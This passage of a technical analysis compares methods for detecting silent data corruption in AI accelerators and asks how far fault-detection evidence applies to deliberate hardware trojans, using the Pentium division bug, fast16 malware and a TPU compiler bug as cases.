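Replay, the method SDCHunter uses, is clearly the strongest in ByteDance's trials, but its perfect score on real GPUs is less impressive than it looks. The trial included only GPUs with confirmed faults, and SDCHunter is one of the main ways ByteDance confirms faults. Scores such as 17.5 percent are possible only if the trial had 40 GPUs or a multiple of 40, and SDCHunter had found 40 faulty GPUs by then. If those were the GPUs in the trial, SDCHunter was bound to score 100 percent.

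The 91 percent from the injection trial is better evidence, because the researchers knew about every fault in advance.

In production, SDCHunter starts only after a visible problem, so most of the incidents that AEGIS detected would not have prompted a replay. Zheng and colleagues hope to run such comparisons continuously, but hashing so much data still takes too much computation.

Ma and colleagues suggest a form of continuous checking that requires less computation. A spare copy of the model would repeat the work of a different replica at each step, and the software would compare the two gradients. In a job with 1,000 replicas, this would add about 0.1 percent to the computation, but it would check each replica once every 1,000 steps. If a replica made an error in one step out of 100, the spare copy would take 100,000 steps on average to catch an error.

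### Protecting the most vulnerable calculations

*TrainSDC* describes a way to protect training without finding the faulty chip. The method computes the queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints of the two results, because errors there are hard to detect later. For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much the numbers grow across parts of the model and looks for a GPU that differs from the others. If either check flags a possible error, the software discards the gradients and repeats the step before changing any weights. The method also scales up the gradients to make them less vulnerable to flipped exponent bits.

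The researchers tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with either 10 or 100,000 corrupted values per fault. They compared it with other protection methods:

| Protection | Slowdown | Rise in final loss, 10 values | Rise in final loss, 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.0172 | Training diverged |
| Watching for loss spikes | Almost none | 0.0172 | 0.115 |
| ATTNChecker (checksums for attention) | 7.65% | 0.0175 | 0.107 |
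| LLMFT (a trained fault detector) | 13.5% | 0.0168 | 0.0943 |
| Watching the size of weight updates and gradients | 12.1% | 0.0108 | 0.0054 |
| *TrainSDC* | 1.65% | Less than 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

The method based on weight updates and gradients follows earlier work by Altenbernd and colleagues. On a smaller Qwen model, *TrainSDC* also kept the final loss close to normal but slowed training by 6.76 percent.

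Its checks missed many errors. In the Llama model's forward pass, they caught 43 percent of the faults that affected 10 values and 86 percent of those that affected 100,000. The final loss was nearly normal anyway, so most of the missed errors probably did little lasting harm.

Making the growth check more sensitive also made it raise many more false alarms. At its most sensitive setting, it caught all 48 small test faults in the Llama model but raised false alarms in 33 of 200 healthy steps. With a threshold 1.5 times as high, it raised only three false alarms but caught just 17 of the faults.

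The researchers treated every fault as a one-off event and switched off fault injection whenever the software repeated a step. A permanently faulty GPU, like those at ByteDance, might make another error during the repeat. It might also make the same error in both calculations of the queries and keys, in which case the fingerprints would match.

### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose that a fault appears with probability p each time engineers run a test. The chance that it stays hidden in one run is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that it stays hidden in all n of them is

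(1 − p)^n

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, engineers need to make this no larger than 0.05. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is approximately 3/p.

| Probability of an error per run | Runs needed for 95 percent confidence | Time at one second per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 seconds |
| 0.02 | About 150 | 2.5 minutes |
| 0.0001 | About 30,000 | 8 hours |
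| 0.00000001 (10^−8) | About 300 million | 9.5 years |

The 0.02 is the observed failure rate on the GPU where one of 50 nanoGPT runs went wrong. A single failure gives only a rough estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 11 percent. At 0.05 percent, engineers would need about 6,000 runs.

The rate of 10^−8 matches that of the rarest errors among ByteDance's confirmed faulty GPUs. A test of such a GPU could run for years without an error.

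Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a faulty GPU by repeated software replay would take 2.9 times as much computation as the whole training run if the fault visibly disturbs the loss in 0.01 percent of steps. If it does so in 1 percent of steps, the search would take about 2.9 percent as much computation as the run.

#### What a pass says about one chip

By the same formula, if n runs produce no errors, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the chip's error rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, for example, the chip might still make an error in one run out of 400.

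Passing a test may also lower a GPU's chance of being faulty by less than one would expect. Suppose ten GPUs in a cluster of 10,000 are faulty and a test catches 30 percent of faulty GPUs, as the diagnostic tools did at ByteDance. The test catches three, leaving seven faulty GPUs among the 9,997 that passed. A GPU that passed therefore has about a 7 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, down from 10 in 10,000 before the test.

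All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the error rate stays the same. But errors often come in bursts, and some appear only when a chip is hot. A thousand runs on a cool chip in one afternoon may provide little more evidence than a single run.

### Inputs that never trigger the fault

The formula also assumes that the test is able to trigger the fault. If the fault appears only with certain numbers and the test doesn't use them, p is zero for that test:

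(1 − 0)^n = 1

The chance of missing the fault is then 100 percent, however many times engineers run the test.

When Lei and colleagues multiplied the inputs to a faulty GPU calculation by different constants, errors appeared only in certain ranges of numbers. They point out that even a test with the same structure as the training job cannot cover every range the job will produce.

Engineers usually don't know whether their test can trigger a particular fault. Suppose that it cannot trigger a share u of all faults, and that the rest appear with probability p in each run. The overall chance of missing a fault is

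u + (1 − u)(1 − p)^n

If a test can never detect 40 percent of faults (u) and has a 0.02 chance of detecting each of the others in a single run (p), engineers miss 43 percent of the faults after 150 runs and 40 percent after a million. More runs of the same test cannot reduce the share below 40 percent, but different inputs might.

Replaying the real workload avoids much of this problem because engineers test with the same numbers that were present when something went wrong. But they can replay only data they have recorded, so a clean replay from the first week of training does not rule out a fault that different numbers in the tenth week would trigger.

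### Why known detection delays are too short

Detection delays are known only for faults that somebody eventually found, so the data exclude undetected faults, which may have been active for much longer.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that half of all faulty chips have frequent errors, which engineers catch after 10 days on average. The other half have rare errors, which take 1,000 days on average. After 100 days, the engineers have found nearly all the chips with frequent errors but only about 10 percent of those with rare errors. The average delay among the chips they have found is about 13 days, while the true average for all the faulty chips is 505 days. (This assumes that a chip is equally likely to be caught on any day it is still in use.)

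If the engineers keep looking for 1,000 days, the average delay among the chips they have found rises to about 168 days. The chips and the methods are the same, but the engineers have had time to find more of the slow cases. A short study, or a study of a new cluster, will therefore tend to report short delays.

Some published delays could also be too long. If engineers count from the last test a chip passed, they may include weeks when it still worked correctly. This error cannot exceed the chip's age, and it is probably smaller than the effect of leaving out undetected faults.

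Statisticians can correct for unfinished cases when they know how many there are, as in a hospital study that includes patients who are still alive when it ends. Operators don't know how many faulty chips remain undetected, because those chips look the same as healthy ones in their records.

One way to estimate how often faults escape testing is to check a random sample of machines that have passed every test against other machines for a long time. Lei and colleagues came closest to this when they periodically repeated whole training tasks and found that the losses matched. They do not report how many times they did this, so readers cannot calculate how rare a fault would have to be to escape detection.

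## What accidental faults show about deliberate trojans

The published detection delays all come from accidental faults. Their relevance to hardware trojans depends on how closely a trojan would resemble an accident.

### Who has compared faults with trojans

Hardware security researchers usually compare accidental faults with deliberate trojans to explain why ordinary chip tests are not enough. Gebali (2024) makes this comparison in a lecture and concludes that neither simulation before manufacture nor testing afterwards can reveal a trojan. That conclusion is too strong, because a test that happens to make an altered circuit give a wrong answer would at least show that something is wrong.

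Tehranipoor (2021) makes a more careful argument in *Hardware Trojan*, another set of lecture slides. An engineer looking for a bug can compare a chip with its specification, which lists what the chip should do. Someone looking for a trojan has to rule out an unlimited range of functions that the specification doesn't mention. For example, a test that multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 6 confirms that the chip can multiply, but not that it does nothing else.

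*Evil from Within* (2023) concludes that integrity checks on an AI model and its software do not cover the accelerator that runs them.

Neither lecture uses records of silent data corruption (SDC) to estimate how long a trojan would go unnoticed. Zheng and colleagues consider what would happen if every copy of a model got the same wrong result, but treat this as an unlikely accident. Any conclusion about trojans drawn from fleet records is therefore an inference, and most of the arguments for and against it have to come from studies with other aims.

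### Why the evidence may carry over

Monitoring detects errors by their effects, whatever their cause. On ByteDance's faulty GPUs, ECC counts and clock speeds looked the same as on healthy ones, and most of the incidents its detector caught led to no visible failure. A deliberately altered multiplier would pass its wrong products to the same memory and software as a defective one, so the same monitoring could miss its errors too. None of these studies included a trojan, but the inference seems fairly safe because it depends only on what the monitors measure.

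Tehranipoor describes ways to detect the added circuit itself by measuring, for example, the extra power it draws or the delay it adds to a signal. Most require comparison with a chip known to be free of tampering, and normal variation between chips can be larger than the difference engineers are looking for.

About one chip in a thousand passes factory tests and still corrupts data, even though manufacturers design the tests to find defects. Tehranipoor points out that these tests do not check for added functions. They would therefore probably catch a smaller share of trojans than of defects, though the fleet records contain no figure for trojans. Even for accidental faults, Chatzopoulos and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not yet thoroughly studied arithmetic units as a cause of SDC.

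Tampering with the design could weaken the tests further. Manufacturers compare a chip's responses with those that the design predicts, so if someone altered the design, the predictions could contain the same wrong answer. (This is also an inference.)

Engineers who see a wrong result tend to suspect the software, and they are usually right. Nicely estimated in *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011) that even on a Pentium with the division bug, software was 1,000 to 1,000,000 times more likely than the processor to have caused a wrong result.

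Once engineers have ruled out software, an accidental defect is the obvious explanation for a wrong result. Suppose a fleet of half a million chips contains 500 defective ones and one that someone has tampered with. If all 501 are equally easy to find, each one an engineer finds has a 1 in 501 chance of being the one tampered with, and no operator would take every bad chip apart at those odds.

The usual response to a bad chip also makes it unlikely that anyone will check whether the fault was deliberate. Zheng and colleagues describe a procedure in which a GPU that fails the hardware tests goes straight to repair. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study repaired its faulty nodes and put them back into service. Google sent some defective chips to their vendors for analysis, but if someone had tampered with a chip at the vendor, the vendor would be investigating itself.

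Removing an altered chip ends the harm if it is the only one, even if nobody investigates why it failed. But if it came from an altered batch, operators who treat it as a one-off defect will miss the sign that other chips may be altered too. None of the fleet studies raises this point.

### Errors that someone chose

Accidental errors aren't selected for their effects, so their average effect is a poor guide to what deliberately selected errors would do. In some of Tyagi and colleagues' simulations, the typical run ended almost normally, but the worst runs produced very bad models. An attacker could aim for a particular part of that range rather than leave the result to chance. Tehranipoor similarly distinguishes untargeted changes, which cause random failures, from targeted ones, which cause intended malfunctions.

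The same caution applies to Amazon's experiments. Their mostly mild results are reassuring about defective chips but say very little about altered ones.

Accidental faults can also worsen with age. ByteDance's faulty GPUs typically made errors more and more often, which gave engineers more chances to catch them. A trojan would not have to get worse, so it could go undetected for longer than a defect that started with the same error rate. If so, the detection delays recorded for accidental faults are too short to apply to trojans, though this is again an inference.

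However, a rising error rate would not prove that a fault was accidental. *Hardware Trojan* lists sabotage of a chip's reliability as a separate category, and *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers tampering whose effects look like ordinary wear.

A trojan also has to do something useful for whoever inserted it, and somebody may notice the effect. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says trojans in GPUs and TPUs could be used to corrupt models, insert backdoors or steal information. Corruption that seriously damaged a model should show up when the developer evaluates it, as with the ruined model from Amazon's node 6. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only for particular inputs, would leave most results correct, so an ordinary evaluation might not reveal it. Stealing information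 need not involve wrong arithmetic, and records of SDC provide no evidence about it.

In at least one real case, attackers deliberately falsified arithmetic, though they did it through software. The Hacker News (2026) describes fast16, malware from 2005 that altered the results of high-precision calculation programs. The security company SentinelOne published its analysis in April 2026, about 21 years later. That is the time to public identification, which may be far longer than the time to detection, because people at the targeted sites could have noticed wrong results much earlier.

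An effect that is useful to an attacker may be hard for anyone else to recognise. For example, Security Affairs' *Fast16* quotes SentinelOne's researchers as saying that they still cannot tell exactly what sabotage fast16's makers intended, because they have not identified all the programs it targeted.

The number of altered chips also matters. A trojan in a single chip might never be noticed, but if every chip of a design had one, thousands of users would have a chance to find it. This seems like a strong reason to expect faster detection, provided that users check their results.

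### When every chip gives the same wrong answer

Replay exposes a defective chip because the other chips are healthy. Suppose three chips each calculate 2 × 3. If one has a faulty multiplier, the results might be 5, 6 and 6, and the mismatch identifies the bad chip. If all three contain the same altered multiplier, the results are all 5, and comparing them does not reveal the error.

SDCHunter, ByteDance's replay system, depends on this difference. Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one replica is healthy during diagnosis, and they acknowledge that consensus cannot resolve a case in which every replica is corrupted in the same way. They consider this unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently, which is a reasonable assumption for accidental faults but not for a trojan in the design.

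Some cases fall between one bad chip and a bad design. Suppose that a share f of the chips give the same wrong answer to a calculation and the rest give the right one. If engineers run the calculation on two chips chosen at random, the chance that the results differ is

2f(1 − f)

If they run it on three chips and accept the majority answer, the chance that they accept the wrong one is

3f² − 2f³

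| Share of chips altered | Chance that two chips disagree | Chance that a majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0003% |
| 10% | 18% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 97.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Two chips disagree just as often when 90 percent are altered as when 10 percent are. But at 90 percent, the chip that differs from the rest would usually be the healthy one, so engineers would send it for repair and keep the altered ones. A disagreement is therefore good evidence of a fault but weak evidence of which chip has it, unless engineers have another reason to think most chips are healthy.

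When consensus cannot settle a case, Zheng and colleagues test the GPUs offline against machines known to be good and with the vendor's diagnostic tools. These tests would probably not detect a tampered design. If the "good" machines contain the same chips, they give the same wrong answer, and the vendor's tools may treat that answer as correct.

The replay could also mislead the investigation. ByteDance's engineers use exact replay to separate hardware faults from software bugs. A fault shared by all the hardware would make a training run fail at the same step on every group of machines, just as a software bug would. The engineers would naturally conclude that the code had a bug, and might spend weeks examining correct code.

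### The Pentium division bug

The Pentium bug of 1994 shows how long an unintended shared fault can last. The processor calculated quotients one digit at a time, using a lookup table to choose each digit from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0 instead. Intel attributed the missing entries to an error in a script. Ken Shirriff examined the circuit under a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). He found that 16 entries were missing, 11 of them harmlessly, and traced them to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition.

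Few divisions used the five bad entries. Intel estimated that about one random division in 8.77 billion gave a wrong result. One of the worst was:

| Calculation | Correct | Flawed Pentium |
|---|---|---|
| 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 | 1.33382045 | 1.33373907 |

The error is about 0.006 percent, which most users would never notice in a spreadsheet or a game.

Nicely's calculation was much more demanding. He was counting prime numbers and adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. The calculation ran on several computers, and he added a Pentium in March 1994. On 13 June, he found that one of his totals did not match a published value.

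He first searched his own 3,000 lines of code. Then he found a real bug in his compiler, the program that translates code into processor instructions, and blamed that for some time. In September he began using a revised version of his program, but on 4 October another error appeared. The Pentium's sum differed from an older Intel 486's by far more than rounding could explain.

Even then, he suspected the compiler again and the circuits that connected the processor to the rest of the computer. He ruled these out by repeating the calculation in other programs, on a second Pentium with a different motherboard, and on a 486 with the same kind of connection. On 22 October he tried a third Pentium, on display in an office supply store. It gave the same wrong answer, and he was certain that the processor was at fault.

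As a safeguard, Nicely's program already calculated each reciprocal a second way, using very long whole numbers. The second method still used the processor's fractional arithmetic in a few places, so its results were also wrong, though by less. The two sums differed by less than the rounding error he expected. Because both methods ran on the same chip, they were not independent enough to expose the fault, which he found by using an older chip.

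How long detection took depends on when one starts counting. *The Pentium Division Flaw* (Deley 1995) dates the first Pentium sales to May 1993.

| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium goes on sale, May 1993 | Intel finds the error in its own tests, May or June 1994 | About a year |
| Pentium goes on sale, May 1993 | Nicely identifies the processor, 22 October 1994 | About 17 months |
| Nicely adds a Pentium, March 1994 | Nicely identifies the processor | About 7 months |
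| Nicely sees the first discrepancy, 13 June 1994 | Nicely identifies the processor | 131 days |
| The Pentium and the 486 disagree, 4 October 1994 | Nicely identifies the processor | 18 days |

The bug helps test the claim that many altered chips would give investigators more chances to detect the alteration. Deley puts sales of the flawed Pentiums at about two million. If each had done one random division a second, one of them would have given a wrong answer about every 73 minutes. Even so, it took a mathematician with a second computer and unusually strict checks to bring the bug to public attention.

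After that, the large number of chips made the error much easier to confirm. Nicely could find other Pentiums within days, and anyone could test one with a single division. An engineering firm confirmed the error on its own machines on 28 October, a software company reproduced it by 2 November, and the first press article appeared on 7 November. So a fault in many chips may take a long time to notice, even if it is easy to confirm once someone finds it.

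Intel had known about the error for about five months when the article appeared. It considered the problem trivial and fixed the circuit in later chips without announcing the change. The company that can most easily find a shared fault may therefore have little reason to tell its customers, even when the fault is an honest mistake.

### The TPU compiler error

The more recent example involves software, but it also produced the same kind of wrong result on many healthy chips. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, described it in *A postmortem of three recent issues* in September 2025. Claude generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing among the most likely ones. On 25 August, Anthropic changed the code that makes this choice on TPUs. The change exposed a bug in Google's TPU compiler, and the software then sometimes misidentified the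 most likely tokens.

The bug was older than the change, but an earlier workaround had hidden it. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Although many chips shared the fault, an engineer looking at individual requests might easily have mistaken it for an intermittent error from a defective chip.

According to Anthropic's status page, quoted in Willison (2025), the problem affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic undid the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, 18 days after first deploying it, when it noticed that users' complaints fitted the same bug. It never reproduced the error on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution.

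The company's evaluations missed the drop in quality that users reported. This was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the postmortem passage Willison quotes. That resembles the way training can tolerate a wrong gradient, and it suggests that testing only the finished text is a weak check on the arithmetic behind it.

Two other bugs affected Claude during the same weeks. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA's GPUs as well as TPUs, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. InfoQ quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that the mixture of reports pointed to no single cause. In principle, though, having three kinds of chip should make it easier to find an error that occurs on only one.

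Replaying a request on a second TPU probably would not have helped much, because the second chip would have run the same faulty compiled program. Comparing the candidates with those from a GPU could have revealed the error, though Anthropic does not describe such a test.

The delay in the TPU case was days or weeks, compared with about 17 months for the Pentium. One likely reason is that many people were reading Claude's output and complained when it got worse. Another is that the errors began after a software update, which gave engineers a date to investigate and a change to undo. A circuit altered before delivery would give them neither, because the chip would have behaved the same way since it arrived. The TPU case therefore probably understates the delay for a trojan, at least one whose errors are too small for users to notice.

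### Comparing different chip designs

Nicely recommended running critical calculations twice, preferably on different processors with different operating systems and programs. SentinelOne's researchers similarly say that checking a result on a separate system would have defeated fast16's sabotage. But this works only if the tampering has not reached the second system. The Hacker News quotes the researchers as saying that the malware spread between computers to produce "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". Security Affairs reports their explanation that this made a second calculation less likely to disagree with the first.

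Detecting a tampered chip design by comparing two machines' results requires a second machine with a different design. But two healthy designs can give slightly different answers. The Pentium and the 486 were relatively easy to compare because both followed a standard that requires the result of a basic operation such as division to be accurate to the last bit. Any difference in a single division was therefore an error. AI accelerators are harder to compare because they add up thousands of products at a time, and different designs may add them in different orders and round at different points.

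If two chips add 4,096 products of similar size in 32-bit precision, differences in the order of addition typically change the total by a few parts in a million or less. Rounding the total to bfloat16 can then change it by up to 0.4 percent, and two healthy chips may round a borderline total in opposite directions. Comparing the totals before this rounding can therefore reveal errors roughly a thousand times smaller than comparing them afterward. Lei and colleagues used the same idea to improve their checksum tests.

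Engineers could avoid the rounding problem by testing with small whole numbers. If every number in two matrices is a whole number between −10 and 10, a sum of 4,096 products cannot exceed 409,600. The 32-bit format represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, so any chip that adds in this format should get the same total in any order. This test would expose even a tiny error if these inputs triggered it, but it would not detect a fault that depends on very large or fractional numbers.

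Comparing whole training runs would work much less well, because models trained on two healthy chip designs would soon have different weights. Zheng and colleagues found that even changing the network connections between identical GPUs noticeably altered the loss. A slightly different loss would therefore be almost useless as evidence of tampering, though a drop in quality on one kind of chip might be worth investigating.

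An operator might get around this by adapting Ma and colleagues' block-by-block copying. The operator could run one block on two chip designs with the same inputs, compare the outputs, and then give both designs identical inputs again for the next block. Nobody in these studies tried this across designs, and the operator would have to set the acceptable difference for each block using measurements from hardware they already trusted.

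A mismatch between chips of different designs would also be harder to interpret than one between identical chips. Different designs usually need different compilers and low-level code, and the TPU case shows that a compiler can cause wrong results on sound hardware. Most mismatches would probably come from software.

Different brand names do not guarantee independence either. Tehranipoor notes that chip developers often buy circuit blocks from other companies. Two competing accelerators could share a supplier, and tampering there could affect both. The best second chip for comparing results would come from a different designer and factory and use different purchased blocks, which may be hard to arrange for the most advanced accelerators.

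### How the methods compare

Checksum tests can find some shared faults without a second design, because they compare two different calculations instead of repeating one. Suppose that every chip of a design returns 5 for 2 × 3 but otherwise multiplies correctly. If one of these chips multiplies the row (3, 4) by 2, it returns (5, 8), which adds up to 13. The check, which can run on the same chip, adds 3 and 4 first and then multiplies the sum by 2, which gives 14. The mismatch exposes the error.

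The check that follows an alarm is just as important. AEGIS seems to check its alarms by repeating the calculation on the same GPU, so it would get 5 again and dismiss this alarm. Repeating the calculation on a chip of a different design would avoid this. Nicely had a similar problem, since his two methods used the same faulty circuit and agreed too closely to raise suspicion.

Physical inspection does not require the chip to give a wrong answer. According to Tehranipoor, it involves removing the chip's layers, photographing them and comparing the circuits with a trusted chip or layout. This is slow and expensive, and it destroys the chip. If someone has altered the design, other chips made from it are useless as references, and the official layout may contain the alteration too.

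The entries below for defective chips draw on the operators' experience and trials. The entries for tampered chips and designs are inferences, because the trials included neither. Except for those about physical inspection, these inferences assume that the altered circuit gives a wrong answer during the check.

| Method | One defective chip | One tampered chip | A tampered design |
|---|---|---|---|
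| Factory tests | Catch many defects but miss some | Weaker, because the tests do not look for added functions | Weaker still if the expected answers come from the altered design |
| Stress tests with stored answers | Miss most faulty GPUs already in service | Work only if the test uses the altered function | The same, and fail if the stored answers came from that design |
| Watching the loss and gradient | Catches large errors | Catches large errors | Catches large errors, but engineers may blame software |
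| Repeating a calculation on the same chip | Catches errors that come and go | Fails if the wrong answer is always the same | Fails if the wrong answer is always the same |
| Checksum tests | Catch many errors in matrix multiplication | Can work if a repeat on the same chip does not overrule the alarm | Can work under the same condition |
| Replay on another chip of the same design | Strongest method in ByteDance's trials | Works if the other chip is sound | Fails, because both chips give the same wrong answer |
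| Comparison with a different design | Works for errors larger than normal rounding differences | Works for errors larger than normal rounding differences | Works for such errors if the second design is independent |
| Physical inspection | Can find the cause once engineers suspect a chip | Needs a trusted chip or layout | Needs a layout from before the tampering |
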